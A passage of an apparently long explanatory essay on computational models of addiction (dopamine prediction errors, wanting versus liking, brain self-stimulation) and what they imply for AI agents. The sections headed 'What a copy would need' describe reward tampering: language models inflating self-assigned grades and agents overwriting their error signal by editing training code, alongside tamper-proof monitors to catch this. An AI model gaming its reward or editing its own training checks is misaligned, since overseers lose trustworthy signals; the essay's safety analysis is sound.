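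With food, blocking worked. Rats made 69% of their presses for the second cue without blocking and 59% with blocking. With nicotine, the figures were 55% and 57%. This isn't good evidence that nicotine prevents blocking, because neither nicotine group had clearly learned to value the second cue. The difference between food and nicotine also fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.08).

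Among the seven rats that had pressed most for the first nicotine cue, Jaffe and colleagues found that the share of presses made for the cue fell from 91% with the first cue to 74% with the second, which was not a statistically significant drop. Among the eight rats that had pressed most for the first food cue, the share fell significantly, from 92% to 66%. With only seven rats, a real drop could easily fail to reach significance, and rats chosen for an extreme score on one test tend to score less extremely on another anyway.

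In his 2021 review, Redish describes the absence of blocking in high responders as "exactly as predicted" by his model. This is an interesting hint, because only a minority of people who try a drug become addicted. He suggests that most animals keep the drug in their bodies at a preferred level, and that his model may describe the few that lose control. But a new experiment would have to identify those few in advance, and include enough of them, before the nicotine result could be strong evidence for his model.

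Giving a drug a single value is also a problem. In one common test, a rat must press a lever once for the first dose of cocaine, twice for the next, then four times, and so on until it gives up. In this test, rats work harder for cocaine than for saccharin. But when Serge Ahmed's laboratory let the same rats choose between a cocaine lever and a saccharin lever, they reliably chose saccharin. Redish thinks the two tests probably engage different decision systems, one habitual and one that plans, which value cocaine differently.

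### Amending the model

Redish never believed that a drug's value could grow forever. In his 2004 paper, he tried multiplying all rewards and surges by a factor that shrank by 1% with each dose. In the worked example above, the surges would then add a total of at most 5 to the drug's value, however often the agent took it. The simulated agents behaved much as before, which shows that the model doesn't depend on infinite values, though the shrinking factor has no obvious purpose in a learning system.

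Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009), in *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction*, proposed a limit with a clearer role. In their model the brain measures each reward against a baseline, which is normally the average reward the animal has been getting. Long drug use pushes the baseline above that average. They based this on experiments in which rats with long daily access to cocaine came to need stronger stimulation before it was rewarding, while rats with brief access did not. The error becomes

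δ = max(*r* + *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*) + *D*, *D*) − ρ

where ρ is the baseline. Once ρ has risen as high as *D*, the surge no longer guarantees a positive error. The drug's value stops growing and later declines somewhat. Blocking also returns, as Panlilio and colleagues found with cocaine.

The agent still becomes compulsive. Dezfouli and colleagues gave it a choice between freezing, which brought a small punishment, and pressing a lever, which brought a severe shock followed by the drug. The shock deterred the agent early on, but after long drug use it pressed the lever anyway. An agent working for a natural reward never came to accept the shock. This matters for preventing addiction in machines because a drug's value can be finite and still be high.

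The raised baseline also makes ordinary rewards worth less, which fits the finding that people with cocaine addiction respond less to money. And because the agent subtracts the baseline at every step, a higher baseline makes the agent less willing to wait for larger rewards. For example, an agent might have to choose between a reward of 10 that takes five steps and a reward of 1 that takes one. With a baseline of 2, the larger reward is worth 10 − 10 = 0 and the smaller one 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent waits. If drugs have pushed the baseline up to 3, the values are −5 and −2, and the agent takes the smaller reward.

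Dezfouli and colleagues admit that one prediction of the amended model looks wrong. If the shock comes after the drug instead of before it, the agent takes the drug from the start, however bad the shock. The model discards this bad news because the drug sets a minimum for the error that nothing afterwards can lower. They suggest replacing the strict maximum with a softer version, or adding a separate pathway for learning about punishment.

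Other evidence suggests that the dopamine surge changes with drug use. Keiflin and Janak describe how cocaine strengthens the connections that excite dopamine neurons. In rats that had worked for cocaine, the change lasted at least three months, compared with about a week in rats that had worked for food. If this makes later surges bigger, the value of drug cues would rise faster and faster, rather than at a steady rate as in Redish's original model. Dezfouli and colleagues, by contrast, cite evidence that cocaine raises dopamine less after long exposure. Both changes may occur, at different times or in different circuits, but a model with one number for *D* can't represent that.

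Redish later moved to a broader theory. In *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process*, Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008) treat addiction as a set of ways in which decision-making can go wrong. Someone may overvalue a drug, but they may also take it out of habit, because they wrongly think it is harmless, or because they care very little about the future. Redish points out that robbing a shop to pay for drugs is not a well-practised habit, so habit alone cannot explain addiction. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (2025) goes further, suggesting that models of this general kind may not match what people with addictions actually go through.

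### What dopamine teaches

All of these models assume that dopamine signals errors about value, but this is now disputed. Some dopamine neurons respond to striking events unrelated to reward, and some respond to painful ones. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) develops a rival account in which a cue's motivating effect depends on the brain's current state as well as on past learning. Vijay Namboodiri, who studies dopamine at the University of California, San Francisco, notes that rats seem able to learn some associations without dopamine.

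Namboodiri published an alternative with Huijeong Jeong and colleagues in 2022. The standard theory is prospective, meaning that an animal hears a tone and predicts what will follow, whereas his is retrospective, meaning that an animal gets a reward and works out what led to it. The two can give very different answers. Suppose a tone sounds 100 times a day and sugar follows on ten of those occasions, but sugar never comes without the tone. An animal that hears the tone has little reason to expect sugar, but one that gets sugar can look back and find that the tone came first every time, which makes the tone a good candidate for the cause. In Namboodiri's theory, dopamine helps the brain learn causes by looking back from rewards in this way.

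If he is right, a drug-induced dopamine surge might lead the brain to treat whatever came before the drug as an important cause, without directly inflating its estimate of how good the drug is. That could still produce a strong response to the street corner or friend a person encountered before the last dose.

A separate challenge to the standard theory is that dopamine may also help the brain learn things about a reward other than its value. Suppose a rat expects banana milk and gets chocolate milk that it likes equally well. The value error is zero, so under the standard theory dopamine has no role, but the rat can still learn that the flavour has changed. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information* (Kahnt and Schoenbaum, 2025) reviews experiments in rats and people which suggest that brief dopamine signals do carry this kind of information.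 On this view, dopamine helps animals learn about the world as well as form preferences.

Defenders of the standard theory can explain some of the results that seem to contradict it. Keiflin and Janak mention that a neutral event might excite dopamine neurons because the animal is in a place where rewards are common and half expects one. Defenders could also allow many prediction errors, for flavour and timing as well as value. That would preserve the learning rule but give up the simple claim that dopamine is a single prediction error, δ.

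Steinberg's experiment doesn't settle the matter either. Her rats went to the sugar port when the light came on, but they would do that whether the light had gained value or they had only learned that it goes with sugar. Still, even Namboodiri calls the standard account the most successful theory of its kind, and in 2024 he was teaching it, rather than his own theory, to graduate students. It seems fair to treat δ as a good first approximation of what many dopamine neurons do, but a poor guide to what the others do.

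The dispute matters less for an AI system, because a program that uses the textbook rule computes δ regardless of what dopamine does in a rat. All these theories also give dopamine some role in learning, so under any of them a drug can make the brain learn something false, though they differ on what the false lesson is.

### What a copy would need

The learning rule alone does not reproduce a drug's effect. If a program computes *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*) and updates its values accordingly, even an enormous reward will eventually stop producing prediction errors. The agent learns to value a reward of 100 at 100. It may pursue that reward at the expense of everything its designers care about, but its estimate is correct and would fall again if the reward stopped. In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) gave agents playing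 the game Snake a "drug" that was a larger reward of this ordinary kind.

Most wireheading is ordinary in the same sense. The language models that Africa and Ting allowed to grade themselves inflated *r*, the reward. Their grades could not exceed the maximum, so a learner's estimate of future grades would settle too. To reproduce Redish's failure, something must change δ after the program has subtracted the prediction, or stop the subtraction from working. Drugs can do this in the brain because dopamine is a chemical whose level they can raise. In a computer, δ is a number in memory. An agent could alter it if it had permission to edit its own training code, or if a bug let one of its actions overwrite δ. A developer might also alter it by accident, for example by adding a bonus to δ instead of to the reward.

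Limiting the size of each error only slows the problem down. If the program in the worked example cut every error to at most 0.2, the drug's value would still rise by 0.02 a visit. Limiting the values themselves works better. When rewards can't exceed 1 and γ is 0.9, no situation can truly be worth more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the program can cap stored values there. The drug's value would then stop at 10, but that would probably still make it the most attractive thing in the agent's world.

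It would be better to keep the error out of the agent's reach. A separate process that the agent can't modify could recompute each error from the recorded reward and values, and reject any update that didn't match. It could also look for errors that don't shrink with repetition. After 100 visits to an ordinary reward of 1, the error in the example is about 0.00003, while the error from the drug is still 0.5. This second check would sometimes raise false alarms, since an agent whose circumstances keep improving will also keep getting better rewards than it predicted. Neither check would detect that an agent had caused its own sensors to report a false reward, because the program would compute the correct error from that reward.

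Nor would they prevent something like a gambling problem, which needs no drug. Suppose a slot machine costs 1.5 to play and pays out 2 half the time. The average payout is 1, so a normal learner would discover that it loses 0.5 per play on average. But if the learner ignores every disappointment, its estimate of the payout rises towards 2, and it expects to profit. Redish's drug also makes the learner ignore disappointments, but it adds a surge that is absent here.

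People who gamble heavily often explain away their losses, and many had a big win early on. In 2007, Redish and colleagues modelled an agent that behaves similarly. When it won, it raised the value of the situation it was in. When it lost, it tended to classify the situation as a different kind, so the loss didn't lower the value of the first. Any agent has to sort its experiences into kinds, and a loss sometimes does indicate that things have changed. An AI system that learned this way could come to overvalue a losing bet even if nothing had tampered with its error signal.

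## Wanting without liking

In Redish's model, an agent keeps taking a drug because it has learned to overvalue it. This doesn't obviously explain why the cocaine users kept pressing a button they considered worthless. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge explain such behaviour by separating two systems in the brain, one that makes a reward attractive and one that makes it pleasant. If they are right, an agent could judge a drug's value correctly and still be unable to stop taking it.

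### Measuring pleasure in a rat

Researchers usually measure an animal's interest in a reward by whether it chooses the reward, how much it consumes or how hard it works. All of these measure 'wanting'. Anyone who concludes that a rat enjoys sugar because it presses a lever for sugar is assuming that rats like what they want.

*What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) relied on facial and bodily reactions instead. Human babies react differently to sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born, before they could have learned to fake an expression. Apes and monkeys make similar faces, and rats make related ones. A rat with sugar in its mouth sticks out its tongue rhythmically and licks its paws. A rat given bitter quinine gapes and rubs its chin.

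The researchers measure these reactions by putting a solution into the rat's mouth through a tube, filming its face from below and counting each movement in slow motion. The rat doesn't have to approach, choose or work for anything, so the test works even on animals that can't feed themselves. The test covers only tastes. It also doesn't show whether the rat consciously feels anything, which is why psychologists put 'liking' in inverted commas too.

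### Rats without dopamine

In the 1980s the leading theory was that dopamine produces pleasure, and Berridge and Robinson believed it. If the theory were true, a rat that lost its dopamine would enjoy sugar less.

In the 1998 experiment, researchers injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons, and reported results for the 12 that still refused all food 17 days after surgery. Rats in this condition can still walk, chew and swallow, but they starve even with food in front of them unless someone feeds them by stomach tube. Eight of the 12 had lost more than 98% of the dopamine in the neostriatum, a large brain region involved in movement and motivation. Three of those eight had lost more than 99% both there and in the nucleus accumbens.

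The 12 rats showed about as many signs of pleasure in response to sugar as healthy rats did, and showed more when the solution was stronger. The eight with the most severe losses in the neostriatum averaged 5.9 pleasure reactions, compared with 3.3 in healthy rats.

The forebrain was apparently still involved in evaluating tastes, so these reactions were more than reflexes. The lower brain can produce them without the forebrain, but then learning no longer changes them. To test whether learning still could, Berridge and Robinson gave eight of the rats a new sweet drink and then injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After three such pairings, the rats reacted to the drink with disgust, just as healthy rats did. In a third experiment, the sedative diazepam increased the pleasure reactions of rats without dopamine, as it normally does.

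This experiment would be weak evidence on its own, because the most depleted group had only three rats. But drugs that block dopamine receptors also reduce how hard rats work for food without reducing how much they like its taste. The review *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reaches the same conclusion from a wider set of studies, though it says only that changing dopamine doesn't "reliably" shift 'liking'.

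Berridge and Elliot Valenstein had found the opposite split in 1991. Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, which activates dopamine pathways among others, can make a rat eat eagerly. The stimulated rats showed no more pleasure reactions than usual, and if anything showed more disgust, which was evidence against the explanation that stimulation made food taste better. Natural hunger and opioid drugs, by contrast, increase both eating and 'liking'.

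Researchers have since found several small brain areas that do increase 'liking'. Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* describes these "hedonic hotspots" as about a cubic millimetre each in rats, and perhaps a cubic centimetre in people. They lie in the nucleus accumbens, the ventral pallidum and parts of the prefrontal cortex. Injecting a tiny amount of an opioid into a hotspot can double or triple a rat's pleasure reactions to a sweet taste. Damage to the ventral pallidum can make even sweet food disgusting.

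### A sudden appetite for salt

A separate system for 'wanting' can be useful to a healthy animal. Mike Robinson (not the Robinson of the addiction theory) and Berridge showed this in rats in 2013. A metal lever slid briefly into the cage, and then the rats got a mouthful of water as salty as the Dead Sea. They learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then made the rats severely short of salt for the first time in their lives. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, although salt that strong had always tasted disgusting to them.

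This is hard to explain with the textbook value function. The rats had learned a negative value for the lever. A standard learner would have to taste the salt again, find that it was now good, and then gradually raise that value.

Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that found the same sudden change in neural activity. Rats learned that one tone came before sugar water, another came before water three times as salty as the sea, and a third came before neither. Neurons in the ventral pallidum responded strongly only to the sugar tone. The experimenters used drugs to make the rats short of salt overnight, then played the tones without giving the rats anything to taste. The neurons now responded to the salt tone at least as strongly as to the sugar tone. Their responses to the other two tones did not increase, so the rats hadn't just become more excitable overall.

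Animals do not always adjust this quickly. In *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, Steven Byrnes compares the salt result with a puzzling earlier experiment in which rats could press a lever for sugar water or pull a chain for food pellets. Thirsty rats strongly preferred the lever only if they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. The others behaved as if they had no idea that the sugar water would be especially satisfying.

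The difference may be that the thirsty rats had to choose an action that would get them a drink, while the salt-starved rats only had to react to a cue. Zhang and colleagues think the brain has separate systems for cue-triggered 'wanting', habits and planning. On their view, cue-triggered 'wanting' can respond to a new bodily state at once, while planning may not adjust until the animal has found out what the reward is now worth.

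### One number for hunger and craving

Zhang and colleagues add a single number to the usual equation. Once an agent has finished learning, its prediction errors are zero, so *V*(*s*) = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′), with *r* the immediate reward. Write *W*(*s*) for the pull that the situation exerts. In the first version of their model,

*W*(*s*) = κ*r* + γ*V*(*s*′)

The factor κ (kappa) depends on the present state of the body and brain. At κ = 1, the pull equals the learned value *V*. Hunger raises κ for food above 1, and a full stomach lowers it towards 0. *V* itself does not change, so the pull returns to normal without any unlearning when the hunger passes.

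Multiplication alone can't explain the rats' sudden interest in salt. Suppose the learned value of the salt lever is −1.3 and salt shortage raises κ to 5. Multiplying gives −6.5, which would make the lever more repulsive than ever. For cases like this, Zhang and colleagues have a second version that adds the logarithm of κ to the value:

−1.3 + ln 5 ≈ −1.3 + 1.6 = 0.3

The lever is now mildly attractive. Making κ negative would also have reversed the sign, but it would have reversed the animal's preferences among different salt solutions too. If three solutions had values of −0.5, −1 and −1.5, multiplying by −1 would turn the worst into the best. Adding 2 to each gives 1.5, 1 and 0.5, which keeps them in the same order.

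The model has two versions, and the choice between them depends on the situation, which makes the model easier to fit to results and harder to prove wrong. Zhang and colleagues admit that the recordings of the salt tone don't show which version is right. A neuron can't fire fewer than zero times a second, so the increase in firing could mean that the tone went from repulsive to attractive or from uninteresting to attractive. In either case, the learned value alone can't explain the increase.

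They also tested the model with amphetamine, a drug that raises dopamine. Rats learned that a first cue led to a second cue, which led to sugar. If the sugar is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the learned values of the first and second cues are 0.9 and 1. If amphetamine then raises κ to 3, the second cue's pull rises to 3, because the sugar comes next. The first cue's pull stays at 0.9, because its immediate reward is zero.

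Some of the rats received binge-like doses of amphetamine and then went a month without it. The experimenters recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum with and without a fresh dose. The earlier binges and the fresh dose each increased the neurons' response to the second cue in particular, and together they increased it further. If the drug had made the sugar more pleasant, the response to the sugar itself should have grown. If it had strengthened the prediction of sugar, the response to the first cue should have grown most, since that cue was the earliest sign of sugar.

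The equation also describes a familiar kind of temptation. Suppose a drink on Friday is worth 1, a clear head on Saturday is worth 2, and γ is 0.9 per day. On Thursday the drink counts for 0.9 and the clear head for 1.62, so the person plans to stay sober. On Friday the figures are 1 and 1.8, so staying sober is still the better choice. But if walking into a bar raises κ for alcohol to 2, the drink's pull rises to 2 and the person drinks, even though they haven't changed their mind about what either is worth. Economists use an equation of the same form, called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, to describe people who plan to be patient but then act impatiently.

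### When the craving doesn't go away

A rat that is short of salt stops craving it once it has had enough. In incentive-sensitisation theory, the equivalent of κ for drug cues can stay high for years. Taking the drug doesn't bring this factor back to normal, because there is no shortage to make up.

In their review of the theory after 30 years, Robinson and Berridge emphasise that the sensitised system over-reacts at particular moments rather than constantly, especially when someone sees or vividly imagines the drug in a place where they might take it. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, typically start to crave a cigarette only as a long flight nears its destination. Stress, excitement and withdrawal can all make the reaction stronger.

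Rats that take cocaine in short binges with pauses between them become more sensitised, and behave more like people with addictions, than rats with continuous access for six hours or more. Heavy use also produces tolerance, which can hide the sensitisation for days or weeks after the animal stops taking the drug. Robinson and Berridge think this may help explain why cravings can be worse after a month of abstinence than in the first few days.

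Uncertainty can also make a cue more attractive. A cue that leads to a reward half the time can attract rats more strongly than one that always does, although its learned value should be only half as high. This might help explain gambling. It also means an AI with a faithful copy of 'wanting' could be drawn to slot machines even if it estimated the odds accurately.

### Rats that go back for more shocks

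Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, tested how far 'wanting' can separate from pleasure. They used a virus to insert a gene that made neurons respond to laser light in rats' central amygdala, a region that helps to give both rewards and threats their importance. They then put each rat in a chamber with a metal rod that gave a painful shock when touched. The laser switched on whenever the rat came within 2 cm of the rod.

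Control rats, whose neurons didn't respond to the laser, touched the rod once or twice and then stayed away. Most tried to bury it. The other rats kept coming back. In 20-minute sessions they took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. Many chewed the rod and got shocks in the mouth. When the researchers put a barrier in front of it, all five rats they tested climbed over, about five times each. The rats even worked to hear a sound that had accompanied the shocks.

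The laser doesn't seem to have dulled the pain. The rats flinched at the shocks as the controls did, and the same laser made rats more fearful when the researchers used it with unavoidable foot shocks. The laser also didn't make rats chew whatever was nearby, because they ignored a wooden block and showed no special interest in an identical rod without electricity. Oddly, the rod attracted the rats only when it gave shocks. Warlow and colleagues suggest that the laser amplifies only things that already matter to the animal, whether good or bad.

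The rats may not have wanted the pain itself. They sniffed the rod closely and sometimes held back a paw, as if they were fascinated by it but trying not to get hurt.

The rats may have taken shocks partly because they enjoyed the laser, but that doesn't seem to be the main reason. In the 2020 study, only seven of 29 rats would work for the laser alone, which seemed to rule out this explanation. *Wanting what hurts* (Nguyen and Berridge, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that about 60% would. However, the rats that wouldn't work for the laser still took about 14 shocks per session, compared with about 17 for those that would, and with such small groups that difference could be chance.

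The attraction also depended on the state of the brain at the time, as the κ model would predict. When Nguyen and Berridge turned the laser off for a day, the rats took only two or three shocks, but they took about 11 once it was back on.

In another of the 2020 experiments, rats could choose between sugar and cocaine, and the laser came on with only one of them. The rats chose the reward paired with the laser about 87% of the time, whichever it was, while control rats split their choices about evenly. An engineer might worry more about this result because the experimenters could create a strong preference for either reward without making that reward any better.

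### Evidence from people

Doctors have unintentionally tested the theory on people with Parkinson's disease. Unmedicated patients are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop compulsive behaviours. Many patients take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors, and Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45% of them may experience strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or pursuit of sex.

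Brain scans suggest why only some patients have this problem. When patients with compulsive behaviours took L-dopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, and looked at pictures related to their compulsion, they released more dopamine than other patients on the same medicine. Among those who craved the medicine itself, the amount of dopamine released was correlated with how much they said they wanted it, but not with how much they liked it. Parkinson's disease changes the brain in other ways too, so these patients are an imperfect model of addiction. But their urges began after a treatment that acts on dopamine, which is stronger evidence of dopamine's role than unusual dopamine activity in people who have already used cocaine for years.

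Other human studies show the same split between wanting and liking when dopamine is low. Reducing dopamine activity with medication or diet makes people want food and drugs less, but does not change how pleasant they rate the food and drugs. Parkinson's patients can be apathetic about sugar and milkshakes but still give the taste normal pleasantness ratings.

The best evidence on how addiction develops comes from a study that followed drinkers for ten years. Those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. The theory doesn't require liking to fall, although some critics have objected to it because drug users usually still enjoy the drug. Robinson and Berridge accept part of the blame for the confusion, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking going down.

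### Objections

People get pleasure from some drugs that raise dopamine, and Berridge and Robinson listed this in 1998 among the facts that might not fit their theory. More direct evidence against a clean split between wanting and liking came in 2019, when Laura Ferreri and colleagues reported that L-dopa increased both people's pleasure from music and their motivation to hear it, while risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors, reduced both.

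One reply is that a drug that spreads through the whole brain can affect pleasure indirectly, for instance through the opioid system. Another is that people may not separate wanting from liking when they rate a song, since being eager to hear the next bar is part of enjoying music. Neither reply is fully satisfying. If ratings mix wanting with liking, the studies in which ratings of food stayed the same are also harder to interpret. The evidence that dopamine isn't needed for the pleasure of a sweet taste is strong, but dopamine may contribute to more complicated pleasures.

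Edmund Rolls makes a different objection in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*. He accepts that wanting and liking can separate, but thinks that wanting normally follows the value of the reward, and that the exceptions often come from artificial interference with dopamine or from conditions such as addiction. This seems right about most of the experiments, which used toxins, electrodes, lasers or amphetamine. Even salt shortage normally increases both, since very salty water starts to taste good, and the salt experiments show only that 'wanting' can increase before liking does. Rolls's point should not reassure engineers much, though, because a system in which wanting and liking separated only under unusual conditions would still pass ordinary tests.

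The theory may also generalise too much from one drug to another. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility (‘liking’) and decision utility (‘wanting’)* reviews evidence that the setting affects heroin and cocaine in opposite ways, in rats and people. A theory that all drugs are rewarding simply because they raise dopamine can't easily explain this. Some researchers argue that heroin addiction doesn't need dopamine. Robinson and Berridge reply that opioids raise dopamine indirectly and that heroin cues set off strong reactions in the same circuits, but they agree that opioids may differ from one another.

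Researchers also disagree about whether dopamine activity is too high or too low in addiction. Dezfouli's model, in which the baseline rises, is based on evidence that cocaine raises dopamine less after long use. Robinson and Berridge suggest that some studies find a weak response because they test people in a laboratory, where nobody expects to take drugs. Studies that let cocaine users prepare the drug with their usual equipment have found a heightened response.

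Some theorists say that addiction is a choice like any other, since people with addictions often resist their urges and respond to incentives. Robinson and Berridge agree that people do this, but still call addiction compulsive. They compare it to starvation. A starving person can refuse food once, or many times, but few could refuse every time. On this account, the urge changes what the person chooses rather than forcing them to act against their choice.

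### What a copy would need

A standard reinforcement learning agent can't have the problem of wanting without liking. Its nearest equivalent to 'liking' is the reward *r* when it arrives, and its nearest equivalent to 'wanting' is the learned value *V*. If the agent overestimates a reward, it lowers its estimate after receiving it. 'Wanting' can permanently differ from 'liking' only if something other than *V* affects the agent's choices, such as κ.

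Suppose an agent correctly values a drug at 1 and a meal at 3, and a sensitised κ multiplies the drug's value by 5 whenever a drug cue is present. The drug's pull is then 5, so the agent takes it. The agent expects a reward of 1 and gets 1, so the prediction error is zero. It therefore learns nothing and makes the same choice next time. A monitor that looks for errors that don't shrink with repetition could catch the problem in Redish's model, but not in this agent, because there are no errors to detect.

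A developer could create something similar without trying to copy the brain. Some agents add a novelty bonus to each action's estimated value when choosing what to do. The bonus should shrink as the agent gains experience. If a bug kept it high for one action, the agent would keep choosing that action while correctly predicting a poor result. A neural network might also develop its own version of κ during training, and there would be no single number for a developer to inspect. To detect the problem, a developer could check whether the agent repeatedly chooses options it accurately predicts to be worse, especially when a particular cue is present.

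The simplest safeguard is to limit κ. If κ can't exceed 2, the drug's pull is at most 2 and the agent chooses the meal. But an agent that urgently needs to recharge may have to put a charger it normally values at 1 ahead of a task worth 3, which takes a κ above 3. Any limit high enough for emergencies would also allow the agent to choose the drug over the meal. In the version that adds ln κ, the designer needs a lower limit as well. If κ fell to 0.01 when the battery was full, the agent would subtract 4.6 from the charger's value and might actively avoid the charger.

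A better design would make κ depend only on a measured need. A low battery would raise κ, recharging would return it to 1, and repeated exposure to a reward would have no lasting effect. This would keep the rat's useful response to salt shortage and leave out sensitisation. The agent could still go wrong if it learned to tamper with its battery gauge, or if the gauge broke and always read empty.

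A designer could also get this flexibility without κ. The agent would learn to predict what a cue leads to, such as salt or electricity, and then work out what that would be worth in its present state. An agent short of salt for the first time could hear the salt tone, predict salt and apply the reward function's current rate for it. The reward function would have to accept predictions as well as real events. Byrnes thinks the brain does something like this when the steering subsystem uses the thought assessors' predictions to compute rewards.

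In this design, the same rule sets both how strongly the agent is drawn to something and how much reward it gets from it. If the agent expects a reward of 3 from the salt because it is short of salt, it should receive about 3, and if it doesn't, an ordinary prediction error will correct the expectation. The agent could still overeat if its reward function gave too much reward for food, but it would be getting the reward it expected.

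## Self-stimulation, and how often it becomes compulsive

In the experiments that gave wireheading its name, some rats with direct access to their own reward came close to using it until they collapsed, but others stopped when they had had enough. The experiments therefore don't prove, as people often claim, that any creature with such access will use it until it collapses. Similarly, most people who try an addictive drug never become addicted to it.

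### What the rats did

The psychologist James Olds discovered by accident that electrical stimulation of the brain can act as a reward. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he was using a hand-held button to give a rat brief electric shocks to the brain as it wandered around an open space, and it kept going back to where it had received the last one. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), Olds and Milner then let rats press a lever to deliver the current themselves. One rat with an electrode in the septal area, near the front of the brain, averaged 742 presses an hour over 12 hours. It almost stopped pressing when the experimenters turned off the current.

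A textbook caption, Macmillan's *Olds and Milner experiment*, describes the rats as stimulating their hypothalamus thousands of times an hour. Rates that high are real, but they come from later work, which Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reviewed. They varied enormously with the position of the electrode:

| Electrode site | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Tegmentum, in the midbrain | up to 7,000 |
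| Back of the hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area, just in front of the hypothalamus | about 3,000 |
| Front of the forebrain | about 200 |

Without any current, a rat pressed the pedal about 25 times in its first hour and no more than about five times an hour after that. Each press gave at most half a second of stimulation, so a rat that wanted more had to press again, which makes the highest rates seem a little less frantic. The effect also depended on where the electrode was placed. In an early test of 76 electrode positions, rats worked for stimulation at 36 and avoided it at 11, while stimulation at the other 29 had no effect on motivation.

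The rats did go without sleep and endure pain for the most effective stimulation. One with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. In another experiment, rats could stimulate themselves three times at one lever, and then had to cross an electrified grid to reach a second lever for three more. The experimenters raised the shock until the rats refused to cross. Well-fed rats endured far stronger shocks for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for a meal.

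But Olds found that rats with electrodes in the septal area, part of the forebrain, eventually had enough stimulation. One pressed the lever 1,000 times an hour when it had access for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had access for 24 hours. A teaching sheet from ENS Lyon nonetheless tells students that a rat with electrodes in the septal area stimulates itself without stopping, even to eat.

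The story about starvation has a basis in other experiments. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats food for only one hour a day, and let them stimulate their brains during the same hour. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent the hour on stimulation and lost dangerous amounts of weight, while those with septal electrodes ate. A year earlier, Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer had given rats food and stimulation around the clock for weeks. These rats stimulated themselves often but still ate, slept and kept their weight. So self-stimulation could make a rat starve, at least when it had only one hour a day for both eating and stimulation.

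At some sites the effect of stimulation also depended on the rat's bodily needs. One rat pressed three times as often when hungry, though only at one level of current. A castrated rat with an electrode elsewhere ignored even a strong current until the experimenters injected testosterone, and then it pressed even for a weak one. Olds concluded that the brain has partly separate reward systems for food, sex and other needs. If so, some electrodes were acting on a signal that the brain still adjusted for need, and others on a later stage that it no longer adjusted.

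### People with electrodes

From the 1950s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in patients in New Orleans. In an account reproduced in HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, the neuroscientist José Delgado describes one of them, a man with narcolepsy who carried a stimulator with several buttons for 17 weeks. The button he pressed most often stimulated the septal region. It made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, so he had a medical reason to use it.

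Heath's 1963 paper, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, reports on two patients and concludes that people will stimulate some brain regions very often for reasons other than pleasure. One patient kept pressing a button that seemed about to bring back a memory. He never recalled it, and the attempt irritated him.

Heath's best-known patient, B-19, was a 24-year-old man with epilepsy and depression. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* reports that he was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) describes pleasure, euphoria, relaxation and sexual motivation. Heath's team, quoted in Huffington Post, said they had to disconnect him "despite his vigorous protests".

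A Gizmodo article gives B-19's total as 850 presses in three hours, or about one every 13 seconds. It also reports that Kent Berridge, who has read the records, doubts that B-19 enjoyed himself as much as the pressing suggests. The evidence of euphoria also calls for caution because it comes from researchers who hoped their treatment would work and from a patient who wasn't in a good position to refuse it.

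Septal stimulation affected other patients much less dramatically. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* reviews its use for severe pain. Only one of six patients in a 1967 study got satisfactory relief, although the others felt more comfortable. In a later group, 12 of 19 got partial relief, and stronger currents produced a feeling of well-being. Another surgeon's patients reported flushing and nausea.

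The clearest human case of compulsion involved a different part of the brain, the thalamus. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a 48-year-old woman with an electrode implanted there to treat chronic pain. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations, though no orgasm. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes their account. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to try to make it stronger. At times she begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back.

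This patient felt pleasure and also wanted to stop. She tried to raise the limit on her own reward, which the rats could not do. But we can't tell from a single case how often this happens, especially since doctors don't usually write up patients who use a stimulator sensibly.

### Mice with a laser

An electrode stimulates whatever cells are near its tip, so it's hard to tell which ones matter. In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015) targeted dopamine neurons specifically, by making those in the ventral tegmental area, deep in the midbrain, respond to light. When a mouse pressed a lever, a cue light flashed, and five seconds later a laser made the neurons fire in bursts.

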